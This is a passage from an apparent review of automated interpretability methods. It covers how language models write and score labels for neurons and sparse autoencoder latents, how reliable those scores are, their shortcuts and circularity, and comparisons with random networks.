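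## Writing a label with a language model and scoring it

Hernandez and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of their 20,000 units. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a language model can have 131,000 latents, and a large model has dozens of layers, so researchers now use language models to write and check the labels. One model writes a label, and a second model predicts the activations from it. Researchers treat the accuracy of those predictions as a measure of how well the label fits the activations, and as a substitute for checking that a person understands the label.

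Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to write and score a label for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. OpenAI called the labels "imperfect" in its announcement of the same name.

### From examples to a score

The procedure has four steps: collect examples, write a label, predict activations from the label, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

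To collect examples, researchers run the network on a large body of text and record the unit's activation on every token (a word or part of a word). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scaled the procedure up to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), using ten million tokens of web text. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, about 15 percent never fired on this text, but only 1 percent never fired on a collection closer to the autoencoder's training data. The choice of text therefore limits which latents can get a label.

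The labeler then sees some of the snippets on which the unit fires, along with the activations, and writes a short description of what the snippets have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable language model, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens emphasised. For one latent, the snippets included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million latents costs $200.

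The label depends on which snippets the language model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the top-activating examples, they often got concise labels that described those examples well but didn't cover the unit's weaker activations. When they sampled from each tenth of the activation distribution, some labels became too broad to be informative.

For the last two steps, another model, the scorer, receives the label and a set of snippets without their activations. Bills and colleagues had it predict how strongly the unit fires on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

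r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[ Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (p_t − p̄)² ].

Here a_t is the true activation on token t, p_t is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all the tokens in all the snippets. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means no linear relation. The units cancel out, so the predictions can be on a scale from 0 to 10 even if the real activations run into the hundreds. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually calculate the score on a small mixture of top-activating and random snippets.

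OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its 2023 labels scored poorly and that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans (announcement reposted by AI Singapore, 2024). Scores improved with more capable labelers, and also when the researchers had GPT-4 propose counterexamples and revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them. A low score in 2023 may therefore have reflected GPT-4's limits more than the neuron itself. Under the nameability definition, a better labeler can make a neuron count as a feature, just as a larger vocabulary can.

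### Four scores

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should above all separate the snippets on which a unit fires from those on which it does not. A latent rarely fires, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly. They propose several scores that use this distinction and take less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

In detection, the scorer reads a whole snippet and decides whether the unit fires on it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. The unit fires on the marked tokens in some snippets but not in others. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with simulation and with purity, a score from an earlier evaluation framework called FADE.

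| Score | What the scorer does | How the result is computed | Range | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation with the true activations | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires on a snippet | AUC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | AUC | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly a snippet expresses the concept (0, 1 or 2) | Average precision | 0 to 1 | The share of snippets with the concept |

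AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, this works out as

AUC = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected),

which is also called balanced accuracy.

Purity uses the ratings to measure whether the unit's highest activations fall on the concept. The researchers discard the snippets rated 1 and rank the rest from highest to lowest activation. At each snippet that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of snippets up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If three snippets express the concept and they rank first, second and fifth, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87.

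A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, a unit might fire on "the" only in legal documents but have the label "the word 'the'". The fuzzing scorer can easily distinguish snippets where "the" is marked from snippets where other words are marked. But the detection scorer has to accept almost every English snippet that contains "the", which is nearly all of them, including those where the unit doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores to check whether a scorer is right for the right reason.

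None of the four scores tests a label that describes a unit's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs on which it fires. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. For such cases, they proposed changing the latent's activation while the model generates text, then measuring how much more likely a scorer finds the label after reading that text. A definition based only on how well a label fits a unit's inputs would probably exclude this latent, even though people can name what it does.

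### When a label is too broad

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 snippets. Its label fits 600 of those, along with 5,400 snippets on which the unit is silent. The label's recall, the share of the unit's 1,000 snippets that the label fits, is 600/1,000 = 60 percent. Its precision, the share of the label's 6,000 snippets on which the unit fires, is 600/6,000 = 10 percent, so predicting that the unit fires wherever the label fits would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

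A scorer that applies the label perfectly is then tested on 100 firing snippets and 100 randomly chosen silent ones. It accepts 60 of the firing snippets. The label fits only 5,400 of the 999,000 silent snippets, or 0.54 percent, so the scorer accepts an average of 0.54 of the 100 silent ones. Its accuracy is (60 + 99.46)/200, or about 80 percent, and its precision within the test is 60/60.54, or about 99 percent.

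A much better label that fits the same 600 snippets and no others would score exactly 80 percent accuracy on this test. The two labels' scores differ by 0.3 percentage points, although the better label is ten times as precise. In 58 percent of such tests, the silent snippets would contain no false matches.

Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes silent snippets. But the precision it measures is for a test in which half the snippets make the unit fire, and they themselves put the real share below 0.01 percent for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. To work out the precision on ordinary text, a researcher needs the share π of snippets on which the unit fires, the recall R, and the share F of silent snippets that the label fits:

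precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

With π = 0.001, R = 0.6 and F = 0.0054, this gives 10 percent again. F is hard to measure because, on average, only one random silent snippet in 185 is a false match. Looking for snippets that fit the label and checking whether the unit fires on them is more efficient, and OpenAI's search for counterexamples did roughly this. Bills and colleagues had noticed during their project that the labels were too broad, and they credit Leo Gao in their contribution notes with noticing it first.

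Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter standard to the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They tested whether each neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the labeled concept (recall) and only on those texts (precision). They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the network uses them to carry the concept. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect.

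This result is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of label quality, because it concerns neurons, which are often polysemantic, and a labeler from 2023. A better labeler might write more precise labels for the same neurons, but it would not change the arithmetic of a balanced test. A researcher who sets the threshold τ in the nameability definition still has to decide how many silent snippets to include in the test and how to choose them.

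### Repeating the test

A threshold on the score won't settle whether a unit is a feature if the same unit can score well in one run and badly in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the four scores change when the procedure is repeated with small variations. They used sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the roughly fifty times larger Apertus-8B, with 100 to 267 latents in each comparison.

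They varied the corpus, the sample of snippets, the labeler and the wording of the label, one at a time. The corpora were The Pile, C4 (a collection of cleaned web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They drew five samples, each of ten snippets chosen at random from the hundred that most activate a latent. The labelers were Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. A model wrote three paraphrases of each label. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

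To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same latent. If each latent gets the same score every time, the ICC is 1. If a latent's repeated scores vary as much as latents differ from each other, it is 0.5. van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. An estimate can come out slightly negative when there are no stable differences to find. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

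| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Labeler | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

The results of van der Ben and colleagues only partly support the charge that nameability depends on the labeler. Changing the labeler affects every score, but it affects all except fuzzing less than changing the corpus or the draw does. The wording of the label makes little difference except to fuzzing, whose ICC is poor in every row of the results table. Van der Ben and colleagues caution that the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may make the scores look more robust to wording than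 they are. They also compared only two labelers, which were of similar size.

A low ICC across corpora can occur even when the scores are reliable, because a latent may respond to something specific to one domain, such as a construction in computer code, and should then score differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the scores disagree even between The Pile and C4, which they regard as two collections of general web text. The ten highest-scoring latents on The Pile overlapped less with the ten highest-scoring on C4 than two random selections would. The Pile also contains code and scientific papers, which weakens their reply a little, but domain seems unlikely to account for all of the disagreement.

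Domain can't explain the differences between random draws from one corpus. In the clearest example, van der Ben and colleagues labeled latent 2208 of the Pythia autoencoder five times and got five nearly identical labels. The simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score stayed at 0.650. They suspect the noise comes from the snippets used for testing. Agreement between labels therefore doesn't show that a score is stable.

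They describe average scores as stable under most conditions, but simulation scores are an exception when the draw changes. The five averages on Pythia were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. With more than 200 latents and separate draws for each, chance should move the average by a few hundredths at most. Something probably differed between the runs for many latents at once, so the near-zero ICC for simulation may exaggerate how much the scores depend on the choice of individual snippets.

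A simpler explanation for the low ICC for detection may be that the test was too short to reliably distinguish latents with similar scores, whatever the quality of their labels. It used ten firing and ten silent snippets per latent, so one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05. Within each draw on Pythia, the latents' detection scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the test and average the results. If one run has an ICC of ρ, the average of k independent runs has an ICC of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), a standard result in test theory. For detection on Pythia, with ρ = 0.178, five runs would give 0.52 and fourteen would give 0.75. So a defender of the nameability definition can say that a unit's fit is its average score over many runs, and that a single run is a poor estimate of it. This is a good defence for detection, but it doesn't help simulation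 or purity unless their true ICC is above zero.

The instability also affects comparisons between methods. van der Ben and colleagues tested three designs of sparse autoencoder and found that the design accounted for less of the variance in every score, on both models, than the four other choices together. Its largest share was for detection on Apertus, at 11 percent in their text and 15 percent in their full table. A researcher who tests a new design on one corpus with one draw and finds more nameable latents can't tell whether the design caused the increase.

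They propose checking the stability of these scores by repeating the evaluation several times with one thing varied, preferably the random draw, because varying it takes little compute and often changes the scores most. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. With 250 latents, for example, two random lists of ten share 0.4 latents on average. Passing is a minimum requirement, because scores can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

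### Scoring without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) reported that simple rules could get high scores on common test data without using the label. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for latents. Chen examined the fuzzing tests stored for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small.

Each test has twenty snippets on which the latent fires and five on which it doesn't. Neuronpedia's software cut the firing snippets to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of them. In the other snippets, the software marked tokens in other positions. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

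Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's code and infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the silent snippets were placed at random instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models' scores. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty. Silent snippets have 3.6 marks on average and firing snippets have 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

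The current version of delphi, the software that developed from Paulo and colleagues' work, no longer centres the snippets by default. But it always marks the same position in the silent snippets, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to pick the snippets for writing a label and the snippets for testing it, so 10 of the 50 test snippets for every latent were also used to write its label.

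Simulation has a different weakness, which comes from mixing top-activating and random snippets. Chen splits the score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − q²) + r_b η q.

r_w is the correlation between predicted and true activations within snippets, and r_b is the correlation between the snippets' averages. η measures how much of the variation in the true activations lies between snippets, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, and q does the same for the predictions. A scorer that predicts the same number for every token in a snippet has no first part, but it can still reach η if it gets each snippet's average right.

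For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues labeled, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulation score averaged 0.160. A scorer could thus do better than GPT-4 without knowing which tokens in a snippet activate the neuron. OpenAI's files also list each neuron's five top-activating snippets first, and a rule that predicts activity on the first five scored 0.227. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used this shortcut. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, but the result still shows that a score of 0.160 means little on a test like this.

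Chen tested whether labels contain any information when the position cue is removed. For each of 49 latents, Chen took 64-token windows of ordinary web text, five in which the latent fires and five chosen at random, with the peak at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. With the real labels, its simulation score was 0.331. When Chen shuffled the labels, so that Jev predicted each latent's activations from another latent's label, the score fell to 0.013. The best fixed-position rule scored 0.015.

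Shuffled labels are a null model, a comparison known to lack what the test is meant to detect. They are as fluent and specific as the real labels but belong to other latents. If labelers were merely finding plausible words for whatever they were shown, the shuffled labels should have done about as well as the real ones. They did not, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the circularity charge. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, also came from distinguishing tokens within a window, the harder part of the task.

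A smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, with 0.194 for the real labels and 0.019 for shuffled ones. The evidence comes from 49 latents of one autoencoder for a small, old model, and Chen did not try the most capable current models as scorers. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to about 11 percent of the variance in the activations, so the labels are informative but leave most of a latent's behaviour unexplained.

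Chen found less evidence that the shortcuts had led to wrong conclusions. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's snippets than on the natural windows for 44 of the 49 latents, although the two sets also differ in length and in the share of random text. But the latents ranked in much the same order on both sets (rank correlation 0.732). The ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on too few snippets to tell whether the language models had relied on it. A general rise or fall in scores is a problem for the nameability definition even when the ranking stays the same, because the definition compares each score with a fixed threshold. Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label, which would at least give readers a baseline.

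### Labels that make sense only one at a time

All these scores test one unit at a time. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that also lets people compare units in pairs. They asked three interpretability researchers to use it on an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent came with example snippets, labels from three language models, and three scores for each label.

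One of the researchers came across two latents with similar directions. The first fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fired only on "state". Each label fitted its latent's snippets, but comparing them showed that the first latent covered every word starting with "sta" except "state". Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, because the boundary between the latents doesn't correspond to any difference in meaning.

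A balanced test would probably not expose the problem. If the first latent's label is "words starting with 'sta'", every snippet that contains "state" but no other such word is a false match, and a random sample of silent snippets would include only a few of these. A labeler who noticed the gap could write "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'". This label is easy to understand and fits almost perfectly, so the latent passes the nameability definition more easily than before. But the latent looks no more like a single feature than the cat-and-car neuron does.

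The nameability definition has no condition about how a latent relates to other units, so someone who thinks a feature should be a natural category would have to add one to exclude this latent. Incoherent splits seem to be rare, however. A classifier extended each researcher's judgments to the whole autoencoder, and the totals were 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 latents. By default, the tool checks only pairs of latents whose directions are fairly similar, so it would miss splits between latents that point in very different directions.

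Latents without a coherent pattern were a much bigger problem. The three researchers, again with the classifier's help, put between 43 and 46 percent of the latents in this category and judged about half of all latents well explained. Those percentages are rough, because the classifier's labels often differed from those in a reference set of 233 latents that one of the tool's designers had labeled with a language model's help.

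Kim and colleagues used the same reference set to test sorting the latents by automatic measures alone. This classified 58 percent of the latents with no coherent pattern as well explained and only 10 percent as incoherent. The reference set isn't independent ground truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and it over-represents difficult cases. Still, many latents scored well even though a person who looked at the snippets could find nothing to name.

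The labels can also influence human reviewers. One of the three researchers read the generated labels before looking at the snippets. For one latent, the labels suggested the idea "missing", and the researcher rejected them after finding few matches in the snippets. The researcher reversed the verdict after seeing that the snippets expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more latents. The other two researchers formed their own idea from the snippets first and did not reverse any verdicts in this way.

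## Checking whether a good label says anything about the network

A latent's label passes the tests so far if a person understands it and it predicts the latent's activations in run after run. Researchers usually also want to conclude that the network learned the concept during training and uses it to produce its output. Critics object that the nameability definition makes such conclusions too easy, because researchers pick features by the same standard they later praise the features for meeting.

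### The charge of circularity

If only nameable units are features, then "features are interpretable" is true by definition, and no experiment can support or refute it. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 latents and 700 of the labels reach the threshold τ. "70% of latents are nameable" is a finding, because the figure could have been 20 or 95 percent. "100% of features are interpretable" is not a finding, because the researcher had already stopped counting the other 300 latents as features. The difference shows when the researcher raises the threshold so that only 500 latents pass:

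| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Latents tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Latents whose label passes | 700 | 500 |
| Share of latents that are nameable | 70% | 50% |
| Number of features | 700 | 500 |
| Share of features that are interpretable | 100% | 100% |

The researcher has removed 200 features without changing the network, and the last row is still 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent for a network with random weights, provided that at least one latent passed. Researchers can answer this objection by reporting the share of latents that are nameable, along with the threshold and the test they used. A paper misleads its readers only if it uses "feature" for every latent when describing the method but only for nameable latents when announcing the result.

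A harder charge to answer is that researchers tune a method until it produces nameable units, then cite the labels as evidence that the method works. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe this pattern across explainable AI, the wider field that tries to explain what models do. Nobody has a ground truth to compare explanations with. As a result, they write, researchers define a desirable property, optimise their own method for it, and then judge rival methods by it, even when the rivals had a different purpose. They also warn that researchers overfit explanations to human intuition. An explanation that highlights what a person would have looked at seems convincing, whether or not the model used it.

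This charge applies only partly to sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained theirs without labels, so nothing forced the latents to be nameable, and finding that many were was a real discovery. But the researchers had looked for a single measure of whether the autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. They report that more training data made the latents "subjectively 'sharper'" and easier to interpret, and they settled on eight billion data points. Nameability therefore seems to have guided at least one design choice, so it can't count as fully independent evidence that the design was right. The latents' effects on the network's output could still serve as a separate check, because the training didn't use them.

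A label can also score well even if people would misunderstand it, because the scorer and the labeler use words in much the same way. They are sometimes the same model, as in part of van der Ben and colleagues' study, and even different language models have usually been trained on much the same text. For example, a labeler might use the phrase "formal connective language" for some snippets in a sense no person would guess. If the scorer uses the phrase in the same sense, the label will get a good score.

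But the label in this example does predict the activations of the network under study, which neither model can alter. Chen's shuffled labels used the same vocabulary as the real ones and scored close to zero. When the labeler and scorer share a vocabulary, it is less certain that a person understands the label, which the definition also requires. Researchers can check whether people understand it by giving them the scorer's task. Researchers would have more difficulty with a concept missing from both models' vocabularies, because the labeler couldn't propose it and the scorer might not recognise it if somebody else did.

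### What a held-out test can establish

A defender of the definition can give a good general answer to these objections by pointing out that a label can fail on held-out inputs, which the labeler never saw. Some labels fail badly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a study of autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, found a latent labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that fired on almost 97 percent of all tokens. Because observation can refute the claim that a particular label fits a particular unit, the claim is empirical, even if someone then defines a feature as a unit for which such a claim is true.

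This answer defends the claim that the unit fires when the concept is present and mostly doesn't otherwise, but not the claim that the network computes with the concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the gap with a ladder of evidence borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, such as the fact that a unit fires when coffee comes up. The middle rung holds the effects of interventions, such as how the output changes when someone turns the unit down. The top rung holds counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place a label's success on held-out text on the lowest rung, and the claim that the unit corresponds to the labelled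 concept on the highest.

Their main example is refusal. Suppose the activations in some layer accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. The prediction would then be accurate on held-out requests, but changing the activations wouldn't change the refusals. More held-out data of the same kind can't show whether the activations cause refusals, because the data would be the same either way.

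A label can also fit a unit well for a reason unrelated to training. The unit may simply pass along a word that was already in the input text. Researchers can find out how much of a label's fit comes from this by running the same procedure on an untrained network.

### Labels for networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on each model's residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text.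 They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder and to score the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

They repeated all of this for several versions of each model, with either the weights or the embeddings altered. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The table shows results for the largest model.

| Version | How the researchers made it | Label scores | Token entropy |
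|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Left it as released | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix | Close to the trained model's | Mostly low |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained weights that turn tokens into activations and activations into tokens | Close to the trained model's | Mostly low |
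| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training | Close to the trained model's | Mostly low |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred | Near chance | High in every layer |

The noise control is the most informative comparison because it keeps the trained weights, yet its latents got the worst labels. The other altered versions have random weights, and their latents got labels about as good as the trained model's. So in this experiment, a high score depended on each word having a consistent embedding and hardly at all on what the network had learned. The control also shows that the procedure can produce low scores. Shortcuts like those Chen found in fuzzing tests probably don't explain the high scores, since a rule that ignores the label should have worked on the control too.

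Heap and colleagues' examples show how a random network can have nameable latents. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before any training, one latent fires on the word "papers". Its top-activating examples mention abrasive papers, student papers and the papers a driver needs to carry. In a re-randomized version, another latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A layer of random weights still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so the autoencoder can give that token its own latent. Every snippet shown to the labeler then contains the same word, but the labeler doesn't always identify that word as the pattern. It described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

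Heap and colleagues give a more general account of why random weights might do so little damage. Suppose a token's embedding x is a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x = Dz + noise.

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a long list that says how much of each is present, with most entries close to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same. If an autoencoder could recover z before a random layer, it may well be able to recover it afterwards. A real network also applies a nonlinear function between the matrix multiplications. In experiments on synthetic data and word vectors, random networks sometimes seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

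Token entropy did separate trained from random networks. It measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples, then

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t.

A latent that fires only on "papers" has entropy H = 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine words into more general concepts. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not rise in this way.

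High entropy is a sign of an abstract concept only when the latent also has a good label, because the latents of the noise control had high entropy too and fired on nothing in particular. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against label quality for individual latents of the largest model. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its label tended to fit. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that fitted well. These are the latents whose labels are some evidence of learning, and an average over all latents hides them.

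Someone who holds the nameability definition can accept all of these results. The "papers" latent has a short label that anyone understands, so by that definition it is a feature, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this computation faithfully. But on this view, calling something a feature no longer implies that the network learned it. Suppose that 650 of the 1,000 latents in the earlier example would pass in a re-randomized copy of the network. "70% of latents are nameable" would still be true, but it would be a very poor measure of what training had achieved.

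Earlier evidence conflicts with this. Heap and colleagues report that when Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer language model with a random one, label scores separated the two effectively. The results may be compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively low when the model was small and that the gap narrowed as models grew. But Bricken and colleagues also decomposed the activations of 512 neurons instead of the residual stream, used a different type of autoencoder, and trained it on far more data. Nobody has varied these one at a time across the two set-ups. The kind of data may matter too. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a fork by a knight, need not be rare in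 the way a word like "serendipitous" is, so a random network has less to pass along.

The experiment covers one family of models and one labeler, and it shows only that average label scores are a poor test of learning. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture things in trained networks that random networks lack.

### Random directions and random seeds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder determines the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random. In a second, "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In another,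 they froze the encoder instead. They ran the main comparison on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents.

For each type of autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents, then used each label to sort 100 snippets into those that made the latent fire and those that didn't (50 of each). Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a latent can get a good label even when its direction stays near a random one, and that current scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

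Latents in this baseline could learn a lot while staying "near" their starting directions, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A latent that starts at a right angle to a direction the network uses can turn until it is only 53 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.6. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions almost always have a similarity close to zero. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which is what the label describes.

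The frozen encoder is a better test of the labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is still more than one might expect from random firing patterns, but like the rotation test in Network Dissection, it suggests that nameable patterns are not equally common everywhere. The comparison with the soft-frozen baseline supports the narrower conclusion that a latent can have an excellent label while its direction is far from whatever direction the network uses.

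Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time, using some much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents, all explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 percent, so the task isn't impossible. The experiment didn't involve labels, since random directions have no names, but it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong parts. Someone who labels those parts is describing units that the researchers never put there.

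No one has a list of the right directions for a real network, but researchers can at least check whether two autoencoders learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm that matches each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights, and called a latent "shared" if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

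Only about 30 percent of the latents were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. An older type of autoencoder was considerably more consistent.

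A latent that appears in only one run can still have a good label. In one of the Pythia autoencoders, a latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, and its label was a vague one about characters embedded in longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared in both runs had better labels. This gives nameability some independent support, because whether a latent reappears under another seed does not depend on which concepts people can name.

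The Supreme Court latent may still be a feature despite these results, because its direction exists in the network's activation space whichever autoencoder finds it, much as the dog neuron's direction survives a rotation. But the results undermine the idea that the nameable latents of one autoencoder are the network's features. Two runs on Llama with 131,000 latents each, 30 percent of them shared, yield about 223,000 different latents between them, and further runs would add more. Bricken and colleagues had taken no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the former. Paulo and Belrose think researchers should regard an autoencoder's latents as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. If they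 are right, a count of nameable latents describes the autoencoder at least as much as the network.

### Whether the network uses the concept

The remaining way to connect a label with the network is to change the unit and see what happens to the output. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, includes this test in his definition of representation. Under that definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Label scores are relevant only to the first condition. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer solve addition problems that it could solve before.

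Freiesleben doubts that single neurons in image classifiers meet the other condition. Part of his evidence concerns selectivity, a neuron's tendency to respond differently to some classes of object than to others. Selective neurons are usually easy to label. He cites Morcos and colleagues (2018), who found that common training techniques, such as batch normalization and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), reduce selectivity without reducing performance. Leavitt and Morcos later added a term to the training objective that directly raised or lowered selectivity. Raising it made performance worse, and lowering it could even improve performance. Because these results compare different networks, we can't tell from them how much a network with a dog neuron relies on that neuron.

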